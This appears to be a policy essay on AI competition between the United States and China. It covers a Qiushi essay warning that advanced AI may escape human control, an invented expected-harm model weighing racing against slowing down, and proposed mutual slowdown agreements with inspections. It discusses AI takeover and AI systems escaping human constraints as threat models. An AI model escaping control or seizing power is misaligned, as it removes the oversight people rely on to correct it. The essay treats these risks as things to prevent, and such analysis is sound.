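In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning about losing control of AI, a danger that supporters of racing often assume an authoritarian rival would ignore. The warning appears in an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) on the problems of governing AI worldwide. Qing writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people didn't expect and might even threaten human survival. According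 to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The Chinese government also names loss of control as a risk in its official AI safety framework, which it updated in September. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect noted this in an interview with Zhang (张, 2026).

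China's leaders may rank the threats differently from Western researchers. In September Beijing dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing is more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. For a one-party state, that includes people using AI to challenge the party. Chinese companies are also pushing ahead with AI. Zhipu, one of the leading laboratories, wants its next model to train itself entirely, according to jacquesthibs.

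Qing calls for technical monitoring, early warnings and red lines to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but doesn't propose slowing down. Qing also complains that unnamed countries have used export controls to split the world's AI supply chain and have destroyed trust between the great powers. Amodei wants chip controls to buy time, but for Qing such controls are one reason countries can't cooperate.

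Qing suggests that countries build trust by first working together on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That is a reasonable start if countries have decades, but it would be far too slow if Paul Christiano is right about the next three years.

The essay is weak evidence of what China would do, because officials can worry about a danger in print and still race towards it, as American companies have. It is better evidence that an appeal to China's own interests could work, since a party that wants to stay in power has nothing to gain from an AI that takes power away from it.

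### An invented example

Suppose that racing raises the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 20%, while slowing down raises the chance that a rival dictatorship dominates the world by 30 percentage points. Count the harm of an AI takeover as 1 and the harm of the dictatorship as d. Racing then adds an expected harm of 0.10, and slowing adds 0.30 × d. Racing is better if

0.30 × d > 0.10

so it is better if the dictatorship is more than a third as bad as the takeover. In general, the threshold is the increase in takeover risk from racing divided by the increase in dictatorship risk from slowing. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

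| Change to the example | Racing is better if the dictatorship's harm, compared with the takeover's, is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Racing raises the chance of takeover only to 12% | 0.07 |
| Racing raises the chance of takeover to 40% | 1 |
| Slowing raises the chance of a rival dictatorship by only 5 points | 2 |
| Racing also raises the chance of a dictatorship at home by 10 points | 0.5 |
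| A rival that takes the lead may lose control of its AI too | 0.17 |

A democracy that rushed to build military AI might end up with a dictator of its own, and Amodei puts democracies second on his list of actors that might use AI to seize power. The case for racing is therefore weaker, because racing adds some risk of dictatorship at home as well as the risk of AI takeover.

The last change strengthens the case for racing. Suppose that if the democracies slow down, a rival takes the lead 60% of the time and turns half of those leads into world domination, which gives the original 30% chance of a rival dictatorship. If the rival is racing, it should also have a 20% chance of losing control of its AI. The overall chance of an AI takeover is then 16% (40% × 10% plus 60% × 20%), not 10%. The chance of a rival dictatorship falls to 24%, because a government that has lost control of its AI can't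 use it to rule the world. Slowing down alone now prevents 4 points of takeover risk instead of 10, and it adds 24 points of dictatorship risk. This is the strongest argument against a unilateral slowdown, and it should worry even people who care only about AI takeover.

The threshold ranges from 0.07 to 2, depending on which assumptions one makes, and reasonable people hold assumptions across that range. A human takeover is probably less bad than an AI takeover on average, but it could be half as bad or a tenth as bad. How long the dictatorship would last also matters. So the two camps can disagree mostly because they assign different probabilities, even if they feel the same way about tyranny and extinction.

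### An agreement between rivals

The example offers only two choices, racing or slowing down alone. A third is for the rival to slow down as well, which would keep the chance of an AI takeover at 10% without giving anyone a dangerous lead. This would be better than either of the other choices, however bad the dictatorship would be.

The obvious problem is cheating. Let c be the chance that the rival secretly races and gets away with it, leaving the democracies as badly off as if they had slowed down alone. Using the original figures, the agreement is better than racing if

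0.10 + c × 0.30 × d < 0.20

so c × d has to be less than a third. If the dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover, the agreement is worth making as long as the chance of successful cheating is below one in three. If it would be half as bad, even a 60% chance is acceptable. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect, though they do have to catch or deter most cheating if people think a dictatorship would be terrible.

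Several leading figures in the industry now say they want something like this. In June 2026, Anthropic said that people should be able to slow or briefly halt the most advanced AI development so that society and alignment research can keep up (Quartz, 2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company thinks this would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. Miailhe told Zhang that if one side refuses limits, the others will have little reason to slow down.

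On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to cooperate but replied that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. A company could stay within the limit on predicting text and still make its model more dangerous with other kinds of training.

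Even a good measure wouldn't help much if only American companies used it. If they all held back together, the United States would be slowing down unilaterally, with the drawbacks shown in the example. But this would still end the race between American laboratories that are months apart, so they could use whatever lead they have over China.

Governments have only begun to discuss mutual limits on AI. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a formal dialogue on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's published record of the meeting adds little detail. Neither government has announced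 a limit on how capable AI may become, or a way to inspect the other's data centres.

Chip controls could help or hinder such an agreement. A country with fewer advanced chips would find it harder to cheat, which lowers c. But a country that sees the controls as an attempt to keep it weak may refuse to sign, or may build its own chip industry, which outsiders would find harder to monitor. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. It would give up some of its lead, which someone in the competition frame would strongly oppose, but it might secure a slowdown it can't achieve alone.
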